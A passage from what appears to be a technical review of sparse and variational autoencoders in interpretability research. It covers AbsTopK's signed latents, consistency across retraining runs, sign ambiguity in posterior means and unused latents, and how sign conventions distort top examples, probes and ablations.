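About a fifth of AbsTopK's latents therefore appear to be signed features, according to the judge. TopK is a rough baseline because its training doesn't give a latent's negative side any meaning, and the judge found opposites there only about 2% of the time. But a judge looking for opposites may also find them between unrelated groups of texts. Pairing the positive side of one AbsTopK latent with the negative side of another would show how often that happens.

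More than half of the AbsTopK latents have only one meaningful side. Among those with two, nearly a third have sides whose meanings aren't opposites, as one would expect if some signed latents represent two features in antipodal superposition.

### Retraining and a contrary result

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) tested AbsTopK for a different purpose in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted to know whether an autoencoder trained twice on the same data would learn the same latents both times. They proved that the two sets of latents must be nearly the same, up to order and sign, if reconstruction is good enough, the data are varied enough, and the directions active on any two inputs, taken together, are close to perpendicular. They wanted signed latents because a split pair, whose two directions are exact opposites, breaks the last condition.

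The comparison covered TopK, AbsTopK and two extensions of AbsTopK. The first extension, iSAE, adds a training term that pushes directions likely to be active together towards right angles with each other. The second, iSAE-ME, keeps this term and replaces the one-step encoder with a five-step one. Each new code depends on the previous one, much as in the full proximal gradient method.

Nelson and his co-authors trained each design several times from different random seeds and matched the latents of each pair of runs one to one by the cosines of their decoder directions. They used the average absolute cosine between matched directions to measure whether the runs found the same dictionary. To measure whether the runs used it in the same way, they counted the matched latents active in both runs on an input and divided by the number active in either. If each run has 40 active latents and 20 of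 them are shared, this overlap is 20/60, or 0.33. The second measure is necessary because some dictionaries allow several equally good sparse codes for the same input, so two runs can learn all the same directions and still activate different latents.

The study used two synthetic datasets, as well as activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2. Every autoencoder took activations with 768 dimensions and had 4,096 latents, 40 of them active.

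| Data | Error, TopK | Error, AbsTopK | Cosine, TopK | Cosine, AbsTopK | Overlap, TopK | Overlap, AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random directions | 0.447 | 0.318 | 0.606 | 0.935 | 0.113 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic, clustered directions | 0.357 | 0.303 | 0.633 | 0.804 | 0.149 | 0.393 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.813 | 0.873 | 0.398 | 0.631 |
| DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.836 | 0.862 | 0.519 | 0.524 |

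AbsTopK reconstructs synthetic data with less error than TopK. Nelson and colleagues put the reduction at around 30–40%, but their figures show 29% for random directions and 15% for clustered ones. On real activations, AbsTopK's error is 7% higher than TopK's for the language model and 8% higher for the vision model.

The synthetic test was almost certain to favour signed latents because every true feature is signed and is negative half the time. The data consist of 4,096 true directions whose strengths follow a normal distribution, with the 40 largest magnitudes kept. AbsTopK has one latent for each direction. TopK has the same number of latents but would need 8,192 to represent both signs. Even so, allowing negative values wasn't enough for a good reconstruction. With random directions, the five-step encoder reduced the error from 0.318 to 0.001, so most of AbsTopK's remaining error came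 from stopping after one step.

On real activations, AbsTopK's advantage is that its latents are more consistent between runs. In Pythia-160M, its overlap corresponds to about 31 of the 40 active latents matching between two runs, compared with about 23 for TopK. This would be expected if one TopK run learns a split pair for an axis and another learns only one of its ends, while every AbsTopK run learns the same line. But part of the difference could come from how latents were matched. The study reports absolute cosines, and if the matching also ignored sign, it could pair a TopK latent with the opposite half of a split pair, as the toy-network audit did. Those two latents would never be active on the same input, so the measured overlap for TopK would be too low.

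Of the four designs, the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error on both kinds of real activations (0.148 and 0.191), but it was also the least consistent, with the lowest cosines and overlaps.

AbsTopK also did worse than TopK on SAEBench when the study applied both to Pythia-160M. It scored 0.330 on spurious correlation removal, against TopK's 0.381, and 0.031 on targeted probe perturbation, against 0.043. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the first test may favour TopK, because the test sets latents to zero, and zero clearly means absence only in a nonnegative code. But AbsTopK won all eight comparisons on the same test in the original study.

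### Why the two studies disagree

Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain the conflicting reconstruction results. They trained all four designs with the same safeguards: the decoder bias started at the geometric median of the data, the encoder started as an approximate inverse of the decoder, and an extra loss term kept latents from dying. None of these safeguards appears in the training details of the October 2025 version of *AbsTopK*.

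A lack of safeguards against dead latents could matter more for TopK than for AbsTopK. A TopK latent can be dead from the start if its encoder initially points the wrong way, whereas AbsTopK can select the same latent for its magnitude and train it with a negative sign. TopK may therefore have had fewer working latents, and some of AbsTopK's lead would then come from avoiding dead latents. Counting the dead latents in both designs would show whether this happened.

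Dictionary size is a less likely explanation. Extra directions should help most when a dictionary is small, and the second study had about five latents per dimension, compared with 16 in the first. If size were the main difference, AbsTopK should have done better in the second study.

### Signed features or more directions

Nelson and colleagues describe AbsTopK as effectively doubling the dictionary's capacity without adding parameters. In one sense the gain is far larger, since each choice of 40 active latents now allows 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, sign patterns. But each added direction is the opposite of an existing one and helps only if activations point that way, which they don't for a one-sided feature.

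The judge's counts for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B give a rough estimate of how much of its extra capacity AbsTopK uses. If each meaningful side counts as one direction, 100 AbsTopK latents have about 116 meaningful directions and 100 TopK latents have about 89, so the gain is about 30%, well short of a doubling. About 40 of the 116 directions belong to latents whose two sides are opposites, and about 19 belong to latents whose two sides are unrelated.

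AbsTopK probably finds some signed features, but its better scores are not good evidence for them. Both studies gave every design the same number of latents, so AbsTopK had twice as many directions, and its reconstruction gain on real activations disappeared once TopK was trained as carefully. The extra directions and a weaker baseline could explain the original gains. They are less able to explain the improved consistency, which is better evidence that these models use both directions along some axes.

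The missing control is a TopK autoencoder with twice as many latents but the same k and training. Suppose TopK has an error of 0.20 with n latents and 0.16 with 2n. If AbsTopK with n latents also reaches 0.16, the opposite of each direction is as useful as a new direction chosen freely in training. That would be strong evidence that the activations extend in both directions along most axes. If AbsTopK stays at 0.20, the opposite directions don't reduce the error. If training works well, AbsTopK shouldn't get below 0.16, because the larger TopK autoencoder could produce exactly the same outputs.

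The larger TopK autoencoder also has twice as many parameters as AbsTopK. To match the parameter counts, one could give TopK n learned directions and produce the other n by applying one fixed random rotation to them. This design would have as many directions and parameters as AbsTopK, but its pairs wouldn't point in opposite directions. If AbsTopK still did better, the advantage would have to come from using opposite directions.

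An easier check would be to repeat the synthetic experiment with the negative strengths made positive. Every feature would then be one-sided, so any lead AbsTopK kept could not come from signed features.

None of these controls would distinguish a signed feature from two unrelated features stored in opposite directions, because AbsTopK can represent either case with a single latent.

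## Signed posterior means in variational autoencoders

AbsTopK gets negative values by changing the rule that selects latents. Variational autoencoders have had negative values since Kingma and Welling introduced them in 2013, because these models assume that every latent follows a normal distribution centred on zero. Researchers use them to generate images and text, and to look for latents that each track one property of the data, such as the angle of a face. According to *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), most variational autoencoders built on Transformers, the networks behind current language models, still assume a normal distribution centred on zero.

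### Reconstruction and divergence

For each latent, the encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a mean μ and a variance s, whereas an ordinary encoder outputs a single number. The mean and variance define the posterior, a normal distribution over the values the latent might have, given the input. During training, the model draws a value z from the posterior by adding random noise to the mean, and the decoder reconstructs the input from z. Bonheme and Grzes (2021) point out in *Be More Active!* that after training, researchers generally leave out the noise and use the posterior mean as the latent's value.

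Training maximizes

average of log p(x | z) − KL(posterior ‖ prior)

The first term is higher when the decoder reconstructs the input well. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For one latent it equals

½(μ² + s − log s − 1)

This term is zero when μ = 0 and s = 1. For a given s, it grows as the mean moves away from zero in either direction, and because μ appears only as a square, a mean of −1.6 gives the same value as a mean of 1.6.

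### One latent worked by hand

Suppose the data are single numbers, x = wz + noise, with w = 1 and a noise variance of 0.25. For a given x, the part of the objective that depends on the encoder's output is

−2(x − μ)² − 2s − ½(μ² + s − log s)

Setting the derivatives to zero gives μ = 0.8x and s = 0.2. These match the general formulas in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019), where the mean is wx ÷ (w² + noise variance) and the variance is noise variance ÷ (w² + noise variance).

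An input of 2 therefore has a posterior mean of 1.6, and an input of −2 has a posterior mean of −1.6. The values shrink because part of any large x is probably noise. Every value shrinks by the same proportion, so an input of 0.1 still gets a positive mean of 0.08, whereas an L1 penalty would map a range of inputs around zero to exactly zero. But the sign of such a small mean is uncertain. The posterior standard deviation is about 0.45, so the probability that z is positive is 57% for x = 0.1, compared with 96% for x = 1.

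Replacing w with −w changes the posterior mean to −0.8x and leaves the variance at 0.2. Both terms of the objective are unchanged for every input, so the second model fits the data exactly as well as the first, but the posterior mean for an input of 2 is now −1.6.

### What fixes the axes

With several latents, the choice of axes may also be arbitrary. Rotating a standard normal distribution in several dimensions doesn't change it, so one can rotate the latents and let the decoder undo the rotation. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) prove in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* that this leaves the objective unchanged if the posterior can rotate too. In their example, three latents for a face's angle, skin brightness and hair length each become a mixture of all three properties, and the reconstruction is as good as before.

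The posterior usually can't rotate because it is diagonal, meaning the encoder outputs a variance for each latent but no correlations between latents. Suppose a linear decoder has two latents whose directions are perpendicular and have lengths 2 and 1, and the noise variance is still 0.25. The exact posterior has variances of 0.06 and 0.2 and no correlation, so a diagonal posterior can match it. After a 45-degree rotation of the latents, the exact posterior has a correlation of about 0.55 in magnitude. The encoder can't represent this, and its best approximation lowers the objective by 0.18 per input. Training therefore favours the original axes. If both directions had length 1, no rotation would introduce a correlation, and the axes would stay arbitrary.

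Lucas and colleagues prove the general version for linear models. The best decoder directions lie along the principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most, if no two components have the same variance and the encoder can give different latents different variances. In linear models with two layers of latents, *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) finds that an arbitrary rotation remains if the variances within each layer are fixed and equal.

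None of this determines signs, because reversing a decoder direction doesn't change its length and leaves it perpendicular to the same directions. The posterior variances therefore stay the same. Lucas and colleagues describe the best solution as unique except for the order of the components. They argue that rescaling a latent changes the divergence, but this isn't true when the scale factor is −1.

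For nonlinear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues show that the noise in the latents favours decoder directions that are perpendicular near each input. They tested the role of the diagonal posterior by training a second version whose encoder also outputs correlations between latents. On dSprites, a standard set of small images of simple shapes, the diagonal version scored 0.33 out of 1 for how well each latent isolated one property of the images, compared with 0.12 for the version with correlations and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder. On synthetic data with a linear structure, the diagonal version scored 0.99 and the one with correlations 0.71. The score is based on mutual information, which is the same for a latent and its negative, so even a perfect score would not determine the sign of any latent.

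Principal directions are not necessarily features either. If praise and long sentences tend to occur together in a set of reviews, the direction of greatest variance may combine the two, with favourable reviews in long sentences at one end and hostile reviews in short sentences at the other.

### What a label can add

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proves that the data alone can't determine the latents of a flexible nonlinear model if the prior is the same for every input. Some transformation always changes the latents' values without changing their distribution, and the decoder can compensate for it. This is compatible with the findings of Rolínek and colleagues, because a diagonal encoder may still favour one of several models that fit the data equally well. The equal fit gives no reason to believe that model over the others.

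Khemakhem and colleagues' solution, the identifiable variational autoencoder, uses a second observed variable, such as a class label or the time of a measurement, and makes each latent's prior depend on it. Their theorem shows that if the priors vary enough with this variable, one can recover the true latents up to their order and a separate transformation of each, which may reverse the sign. For normal latents where only the variance depends on the label, the theorem matches the squares of the learned and true latents, which don't determine their signs.

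If the model learns the prior means, a label such as "favourable review" doesn't determine which end of a sentiment latent is positive. Suppose the learned prior mean is 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for hostile ones. Negating the latent, its decoder direction and both prior means gives an equally good model. A researcher can establish which end is positive by fixing the prior means in advance, or by checking after training where the labelled reviews fall.

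Later work has not removed these limits. The guarantee assumes unlimited data, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that it gives practitioners no indication of how much is enough. Nelson and colleagues' theorem for sparse autoencoders with signed latents needs no labels, but it too identifies latents only up to order and sign.

### Zero as the centre of the prior

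In the one-latent example, the posterior mean is 0 when x is 0, the average input. The posterior variance is still 0.2, so the encoder's estimate of the latent is fairly precise and the divergence is not zero.

| Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Divergence | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.68 | Well above average |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.40 | Close to average |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | The posterior is no more specific than the prior |

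The second and third rows have the same posterior mean, so a researcher who looks only at means can't tell them apart. For example, a sentiment latent could have the second row's values on a review of average warmth and the third row's values on a train timetable.

The average also depends on the training data. If most reviews are favourable, a mean of 0 corresponds to a mildly favourable review, and a neutral review gets a negative value.

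One-sided features cause the most trouble. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on 1% of inputs and is absent from the rest. Its average is 0.01 and its standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.0995. A linear variational autoencoder with very little noise standardises the feature, because this gives the latent the prior's mean and variance. (In the one-latent example, x has variance 1.25, so 0.8x has variance 0.8, and the posterior variance of 0.2 brings the total to 1.) The values are then

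feature present: (1 − 0.01) ÷ 0.0995 = 9.95

feature absent: (0 − 0.01) ÷ 0.0995 = −0.10

The latent is negative on 99% of inputs. A researcher who assumed that the sign was meaningful would look for something those inputs share, but they share only the absence of the feature. If training had produced the opposite orientation, the latent would be −9.95 when the feature is present and 0.10 when it is absent.

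| Share of inputs with the feature | Value when present | Value when absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.95 | −0.10 |
| 10% | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| 50% | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.33 | −3.00 |

A feature present on half of the inputs looks exactly like a balanced pair of opposites. When a feature is present on 90% of the inputs, the inputs without it have the most extreme values.

A nonlinear autoencoder can represent the feature's presence with values smaller than 9.95 by mapping it to the top 1% of the prior, which begins at 2.33. If the latent's values follow the prior, they average about 2.67 when the feature is present and are still negative on average, at about −0.03, when it is absent.

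For rare features, the mistake is often visible in the distribution of values. The one-sided feature has a tall peak at −0.10, a small one at 9.95, and no peak lower than these. A signed feature that is present on 1% of inputs, with strength 1 in 90% of those cases and −1 in the rest, has a third group of values near −10.1. In both cases, subtracting the most common value moves the value for absence back to zero. This doesn't work for a feature present on half of the inputs, because the two peaks are equally tall.

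### Latents that the decoder ignores

Variational autoencoders often leave some latents unused. On every input, the posterior of an unused latent is almost the same as the prior, and the decoder's output does not depend on that latent. In the linear case, this happens to any axis whose variance is below the noise variance. The one-sided feature above has a variance of 0.0099, so a model that fixed the noise variance at 0.25 would give it no latent.

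Lucas and colleagues measured the effect in nonlinear models with 200 latents, trained on images of handwritten digits. When they fixed the noise variance at 10, about 90% of the latents were unused. The share fell to 27% at a variance of 1 and to zero at 0.01. They counted a latent as unused if its divergence from the prior was below 0.01 on at least 99% of inputs. A latent that perfectly tracked a feature present in 1% of inputs and returned to the prior on all other inputs would meet this criterion, so the count can include latents for rare features.

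Locatello and colleagues had observed that posterior means are more correlated with one another than the noisy values drawn from the posteriors are, and Bonheme and Grzes studied unused latents to explain why. Used latents have small posterior variances, so their means and noisy values nearly coincide, and the difference must come from the unused latents. In a model with ten latents trained on dSprites, Bonheme and Grzes found that one used latent became more correlated with all three unused latents over 300,000 training steps. In another type of model, the total correlation of the means, a measure of how far a set of variables is from being independent, reached about 2 at some settings. For the used latents alone, it stayed below about 0.035.

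These correlations can be strong even though the means are tiny, because correlation ignores scale. Suppose a used latent has means with a standard deviation of 1, and an unused latent's mean is always −0.01 times the first one's. The correlation between the means is −1, although the second mean usually stays between −0.02 and 0.02. Adding noise with a variance of 1 to the second latent weakens the correlation to about −0.01.

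The unused latent has almost no decoder direction, so these two latents aren't opposite ends of one axis, although they would look that way in a table of correlations. Standardising all the latents before an analysis, which is common practice, hides the one visible difference between them by enlarging the unused latent's tiny values a hundredfold. A divergence near zero still identifies the unused latent.

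Bonheme and Grzes advise removing unused latents before using the means for other tasks. They leave open whether latents become unused because they are correlated with others, or become correlated because they are unused. However, Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026) found in *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models* that classifiers trained on the latents did slightly but consistently better with the unused ones included, as long as the values were normalised. The means of unused latents therefore contain some information about the input, even though the decoder doesn't use it. That may justify keeping them in a classifier, but it doesn't help interpret their signs, because neither sign corresponds to a change in the reconstruction.

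### Using the variance to mark absence

Bonheme and Grzes call a latent mixed if it is used on some inputs and not on others. When the feature is absent, a mixed latent has a mean near 0 and a variance near 1. When the feature is present, the variance is small and the mean gives the value, which may be negative. Because the variance shows whether the feature is present, a mean of 0 can represent a value of 0 rather than absence. The variance is essential, since Clapham and colleagues find that the means alone don't reliably separate mixed latents from those used on every input.

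Ordinary variational autoencoders tend not to learn latents that are active on some inputs and off on others. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain that a latent with a variance of 1 sends only noise to the decoder. The simplest way to block the noise is to set the decoder weight to zero, but this blocks the latent on every input. Their method, VAEase, instead multiplies each latent's noisy value by 1 − σ, where σ is the posterior's standard deviation. If a feature is absent and σ is 1, the decoder receives exactly 0. If the latent has a mean of −2 and σ is 0.05, the decoder receives about −1.9. The latent can thus be positive, negative or off.

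Lu and colleagues tested this on synthetic data from three four-dimensional subspaces. An ideal signed code would use four latents for each subspace. The ordinary variational autoencoder used the same set of about 13 latents for every subspace, close to the 12 needed for all three together, while VAEase used five, four and four. A sparse autoencoder with a logarithmic penalty used eight for each. Splitting four signed dimensions into pairs of nonnegative latents would also take eight, but they define their sparse autoencoders without requiring nonnegative codes, so the match may be a coincidence.

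They also trained the models on activations from a Pythia language model and on text embeddings, vectors that summarise whole texts:

| Model | Pythia: error | Pythia: active latents | Embeddings: error | Embeddings: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 45.1 | 30.0 | 0.217 | 30.0 |
| Variational autoencoder | 48.0 | 87.9 | 0.277 | 90.0 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 | 0.187 | 16.7 |

VAEase had the lowest error and the fewest active latents on both. Lu and colleagues did not try to interpret the latents, so nobody knows how many of them are meaningful at both positive and negative values. Still, the result shows that a code with signed values can be sparse without selecting a fixed number of latents.

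### Variational sparse autoencoders

*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) added the variational objective to a TopK autoencoder for language models. Baker and Li expected the noise to push features apart and organise them better. In the equations of their first version, the posterior means are signed because the encoder has no ReLU. The variance is fixed at 1, and TopK selects among the noisy values.

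The released code differs in that it applies a ReLU to the means, so they can't be negative. When the variance is fixed, the code also adds no noise, and the divergence reduces to half the sum of the squared means. A revised version of the paper accordingly describes the fixed-variance model as an ordinary TopK autoencoder with a squared penalty on its latents.

Like an L1 penalty, this sum-of-squares penalty is the same for a split pair as for a signed latent, but unlike L1, it is lower when a value is divided among duplicate latents. A latent with the value 1 adds 1 to the sum of squares, whereas two copies with the value 0.5 together add only 0.5 and give the same reconstruction.

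In early results on Pythia-70M, the variational version reconstructed activations slightly worse by most measures and had many more dead latents. Baker and Li attribute this to the penalty, which also applies to latents that TopK hasn't selected.

The revised version turns sampling on, which makes reconstruction much worse. A TopK autoencoder explained 90% of the variance in the activations without noise and about 33% with it. Removing the divergence from the objective recovered only two percentage points, so the noise causes nearly all of the drop. It changes which latents TopK selects. In one trained autoencoder with 256 active latents, only 29% of those selected were among the 256 with the largest means. Another 24% had a mean of exactly zero and were active only because of noise. TopK selects by magnitude here, so about half of that 24% would have reached the decoder with negative values,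 even though no mean was negative.

Less noise helped, but not enough:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Variance explained | Overlap between two passes over the same input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 25% | 0.08 |
| 0.22 | 47% | 0.11 |
| 0.08 | 72% | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 0.29 |

Overlap here is the ratio that Nelson and colleagues used to compare training runs, and it would be 0.07 by chance. A version with JumpReLU thresholds selected its latents more consistently, with an overlap of about 0.7 at comparable sparsity. But it still explained at most 79% of the variance, compared with 92% without noise.

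These failures come from adding noise before a hard selection, and they would probably occur with signed means too. Only one direct comparison involves sign, between versions with and without the ReLU on the means. Removing the ReLU changed each of the four measures Baker and Li tracked by at least 15 times the standard deviation between training runs. However, runs of the same version varied very little, so these changes could still be small in absolute terms.

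Baker and Li also compared their fixed-variance model with TopK on two tests where AbsTopK had originally beaten TopK, and the results conflicted. With equal numbers of working latents, their model scored 0.10 against TopK's 0.02 on spurious correlation removal, but 0.11 against 0.19 on targeted probe perturbation. They cite a 2026 audit by Chanin that recommends against using either test, which makes AbsTopK's lead on them less impressive.

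### Priors without negative values

A ReLU on the means fits awkwardly with a normal prior, which expects half of all values to be negative. A variational model can avoid the mismatch with a prior that covers only nonnegative numbers. One example is the exponential distribution, whose density e^(−z) is highest at zero. Take the one-latent example again, with w = 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, and change only the prior:

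| x | Normal prior: posterior mean | Exponential prior: posterior mean | Exponential prior: most probable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.80 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The last column is ReLU(x − 0.25), the shifted ReLU that *AbsTopK* derives from an L1 penalty with nonnegative latents. The two match because the logarithm of the exponential density is −z, which acts as an L1 penalty when z is nonnegative. The prior also fixes the orientation, since negating the latent would give it values that have no probability under the prior. As a result, w and −w are no longer interchangeable and describe data with tails on opposite sides of zero.

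The posterior mean, however, is never zero. Even at x = −1, some positive values remain possible, and averaging over them gives 0.16. So a nonnegative posterior mean can't mark an absent feature with a zero, as a ReLU encoder does, unless the prior assigns some probability to zero itself. Baker and Li suggest a spike-and-slab prior for future work, which combines a probability of exactly zero (the spike) with a distribution over the other values (the slab). A normal slab would suit a signed feature that is usually absent, and an exponential slab would suit a one-sided feature.

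A researcher can also keep the normal prior and split the latents afterwards. *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder with a ReLU and 20 latents to the 10 latents of a variational autoencoder trained on images. Twenty is exactly enough to represent each original latent with one latent for positive values and one for negative values, although the paper's stated reason for using 20 is that dictionaries are usually made larger than their input.

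Splitting a latent into its positive and negative parts makes every value nonnegative but leaves the zero point where it was. If a latent is 9.95 when the 1% feature is present and −0.10 when it is absent, splitting at zero produces one latent that is active on 1% of inputs and another that is 0.10 on the other 99%. The second would look like a separate, dense feature. The sparse autoencoder can avoid this by using its biases to split at −0.10 instead, so it needs only one nonnegative latent.

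## How each sign convention changes common readings

Suppose 60% of reviews are glowing (a = 1), 20% are neutral (a = 0) and 20% are hostile (a = −1). Then a has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The four codes below all reconstruct a exactly. The posterior mean comes from a linear variational autoencoder that has very little noise and standardises a.

| Review | Split pair | Shifted latent | Sparse signed latent | Posterior mean |
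|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glowing | 1 and 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neutral | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hostile | 0 and 1 | 0 | −1 | −1.75 |

Although the codes contain the same information, five common ways of reading a latent go wrong differently in each:

| Reading | Split pair | Shifted latent | Sparse signed latent | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | Each latent shows one end | Show the high end; the low end looks inactive | Show the positive end | Show the positive end, or only the rarer end if ranked by magnitude |
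| Average of a group, half glowing and half hostile | 0.5 in each latent, so one alone suggests mild praise | 1, the same as for neutral reviews | 0, the same as for neutral reviews | −0.5, the same as for neutral reviews |
| Correlation with a label | Each latent misses differences on the other side | May be reversed | May be reversed | May be reversed |
| Setting the latent to zero | Removes one half of the axis | Makes every review hostile | Makes every review neutral | Makes every review average |
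| Steering below zero | Applies a value the encoder can't produce | Applies a value the encoder can't produce | Applies an ordinary value, within limits | Applies an ordinary value, but one measured from the average |

### Examples from one end

According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), most automated methods for explaining latents collect the texts that activate a latent most strongly and ask a language model to describe them. One type of explanation on Neuronpedia uses the 24 tokens around the maximum activation. For the first latent of the pair, such a method would correctly describe glowing reviews and not mention hostile ones. A signed latent ranked by value would get the same description, even though it also takes negative values on hostile reviews.

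Ranking examples by magnitude doesn't reliably solve the problem. The posterior mean is −1.75 on hostile reviews and 0.75 on glowing ones, so the top examples would all be hostile, even though glowing reviews are three times as common.

Delisle and Tan show the explainer up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quartile of the latent's nonzero activations. For a shifted latent, these examples would cover most of the range but leave out the most hostile reviews, where the latent is exactly zero. In a split pair, hostile reviews don't activate the first latent at all, so its examples can't show the half of the feature that the second latent represents.

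Their test of the descriptions could also miss the problem. A second model uses only the description to predict whether the latent is active on each text. Up to 50 texts activate the latent, and 50 random texts don't. If most of the random texts aren't reviews, the description "product reviews" would score well without mentioning sentiment. Delisle and Tan also use harder inactive texts, which activate a latent with a similar decoder direction. For a split pair, the most useful inactive texts would activate the opposed latent, whose decoder direction is as dissimilar as possible.

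*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) gives the explainer some information about the opposite direction. Besides example texts, the explainer receives the ten tokens that the latent's decoder direction makes most likely and the ten it makes least likely. Reversing a direction swaps these lists, so when two latents form a split pair, the tokens one suppresses should be roughly those the other promotes. But the lists describe effects on the model's output, and don't show which texts lie in the opposite direction.

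Some researchers describe both ends of a unit's range. Many neurons in the visual cortex resemble shifted latents because they have a raised resting rate that some images reduce. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) therefore looks for the images that produce the highest and lowest responses from each neuron in monkeys. It scales 1.2 million photographs so that contrast can't explain the differences in response, then runs them through a model that predicts how the neurons respond.

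*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) asks for separate descriptions of a language model neuron's positive and negative activations, each at most 50 words. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* samples eight top texts and four random active ones from each side of a signed latent. The paper also had judges assess whether the two sides of each latent were opposites. They agreed that this was the case for only 2 of 135 latents, so you can't reliably infer what one side represents from the other side's label.

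### Averages and pooled values

Three of the four codes here are linear functions of a, so in them a group of reviews that is half glowing and half hostile has the same average as a neutral group. The fourth, the pair, keeps positive and negative values from cancelling, but this helps only if the researcher looks at both latents. An average of 0.5 in the first latent alone could also come from a group in which every review is mildly favourable.

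For a signed latent, averaging the magnitudes as well solves the problem, since the average magnitude is 1 for the divided group and 0 for the neutral one. For the posterior mean, the averages are 1.25 and 0.5, because its magnitude measures distance from the average review instead of from neutral. Taking magnitudes doesn't change the shifted latent, which is never negative, so the researcher would have to subtract 1 first.

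Max-pooling, which summarises a text by a latent's largest value across its tokens, can also discard the negative values of a signed latent. If the latent has the values −3, −0.1 and 0.2 on three tokens, max-pooling keeps 0.2 and drops −3, the value with the largest magnitude. A split pair would keep 0.2 in one latent and 3 in the other.

Replacing activations with pre-activations doesn't help much if they are still max-pooled. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained classifiers on max-pooled pre-activations and found that they performed as well as classifiers on max-pooled activations, but no better. This is expected for an encoder with a ReLU, because the two maxima are the same whenever at least one token has a positive pre-activation. If all the pre-activations are negative, max-pooling keeps the one closest to zero and discards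 the most negative. Recording the minimum too would preserve it.

### Correlations and sparse probes

Sparse probing predicts a label from a few latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) chooses the latents whose average values differ most, in either direction, between texts with and without the label, then trains a classifier on them. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) chooses latents by the same rule. This rule works for either sign convention when the two classes lie at opposite ends of the feature. For example, the averages for glowing and hostile reviews differ by 1 for each latent of the pair and by 2 for the signed latent.

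The rule can fail for a signed latent when one class includes both positive and negative values of the feature. Suppose the label marks reviews with strong opinions, half of them glowing and half hostile. The signed latent averages 0 on both strong and neutral reviews, so the rule would never choose it. In the nonnegative pair, each latent averages 0.5 higher on strong reviews than on neutral ones, and the sum of the two predicts the label perfectly.

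*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* suggests that normalising by each latent's mean activation would make the selection more robust. This is reasonable for nonnegative latents, but the mean of a signed latent can be close to zero, and dividing by it would inflate the latent's score. The standard deviation would be safer.

One latent of a pair can also correlate strongly with a label it can't detect. Across the whole collection, the first latent's correlation with the label "hostile" is −0.61. But the latent is 0 on both hostile and neutral reviews, so the correlation comes entirely from the glowing ones.

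To find latents that detect a word's first letter, *A is for Absorption* (2024) tried several methods, including taking the latent with the highest positive weight in a probe. That suits the nonnegative latents it studied, but in a signed code it would miss a good latent if training had reversed its sign. The signed latent's correlation with "hostile" is −0.88 in one orientation and 0.88 in the other, so averaging the correlation over training runs could give zero. A shifted latent can also be reversed, since 1 − a with the decoder direction −d reconstructs sentiment just as well as a + 1 with d.

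Even with the orientation settled, a correlation poorly predicts what an intervention will do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared correlations with intervention effects in four language models. In one example, Gemma 2 9B assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the language commonly spoken in Turkey. Setting the latent most associated with the task to zero barely changed this probability, while setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raised it to 0.403.

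Across single-latent ablations that had any effect, linear probes predicted the right sign in 17–35% of cases. Predictions from the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in the activation, had the right sign in 91–97%. A prediction of zero counted as wrong, and many latents had a probe prediction of zero because they were active only on earlier tokens, while the probe was applied to the last token. The low figure for probes therefore doesn't mean that their signs were usually reversed.

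### Setting a latent to zero

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of image models, uses ablation because ablation has no strength setting to tune. But setting a latent to zero is still a choice of value, and zero corresponds to a different sentiment in each code. The main alternative is mean ablation, which replaces a latent with its average over a reference set.

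| Intervention | Glowing becomes | Neutral becomes | Hostile becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the first latent of the pair | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Zero both latents of the pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero the shifted latent | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Zero the signed latent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero the posterior mean | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Replace the first latent of the pair with its mean | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Replace every latent on the axis with its mean, in any code | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

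A researcher who zeroed only the first latent of the pair might conclude that the model doesn't use sentiment to process hostile reviews. Zeroing the shifted latent instead makes the model represent every positive and neutral review as hostile.

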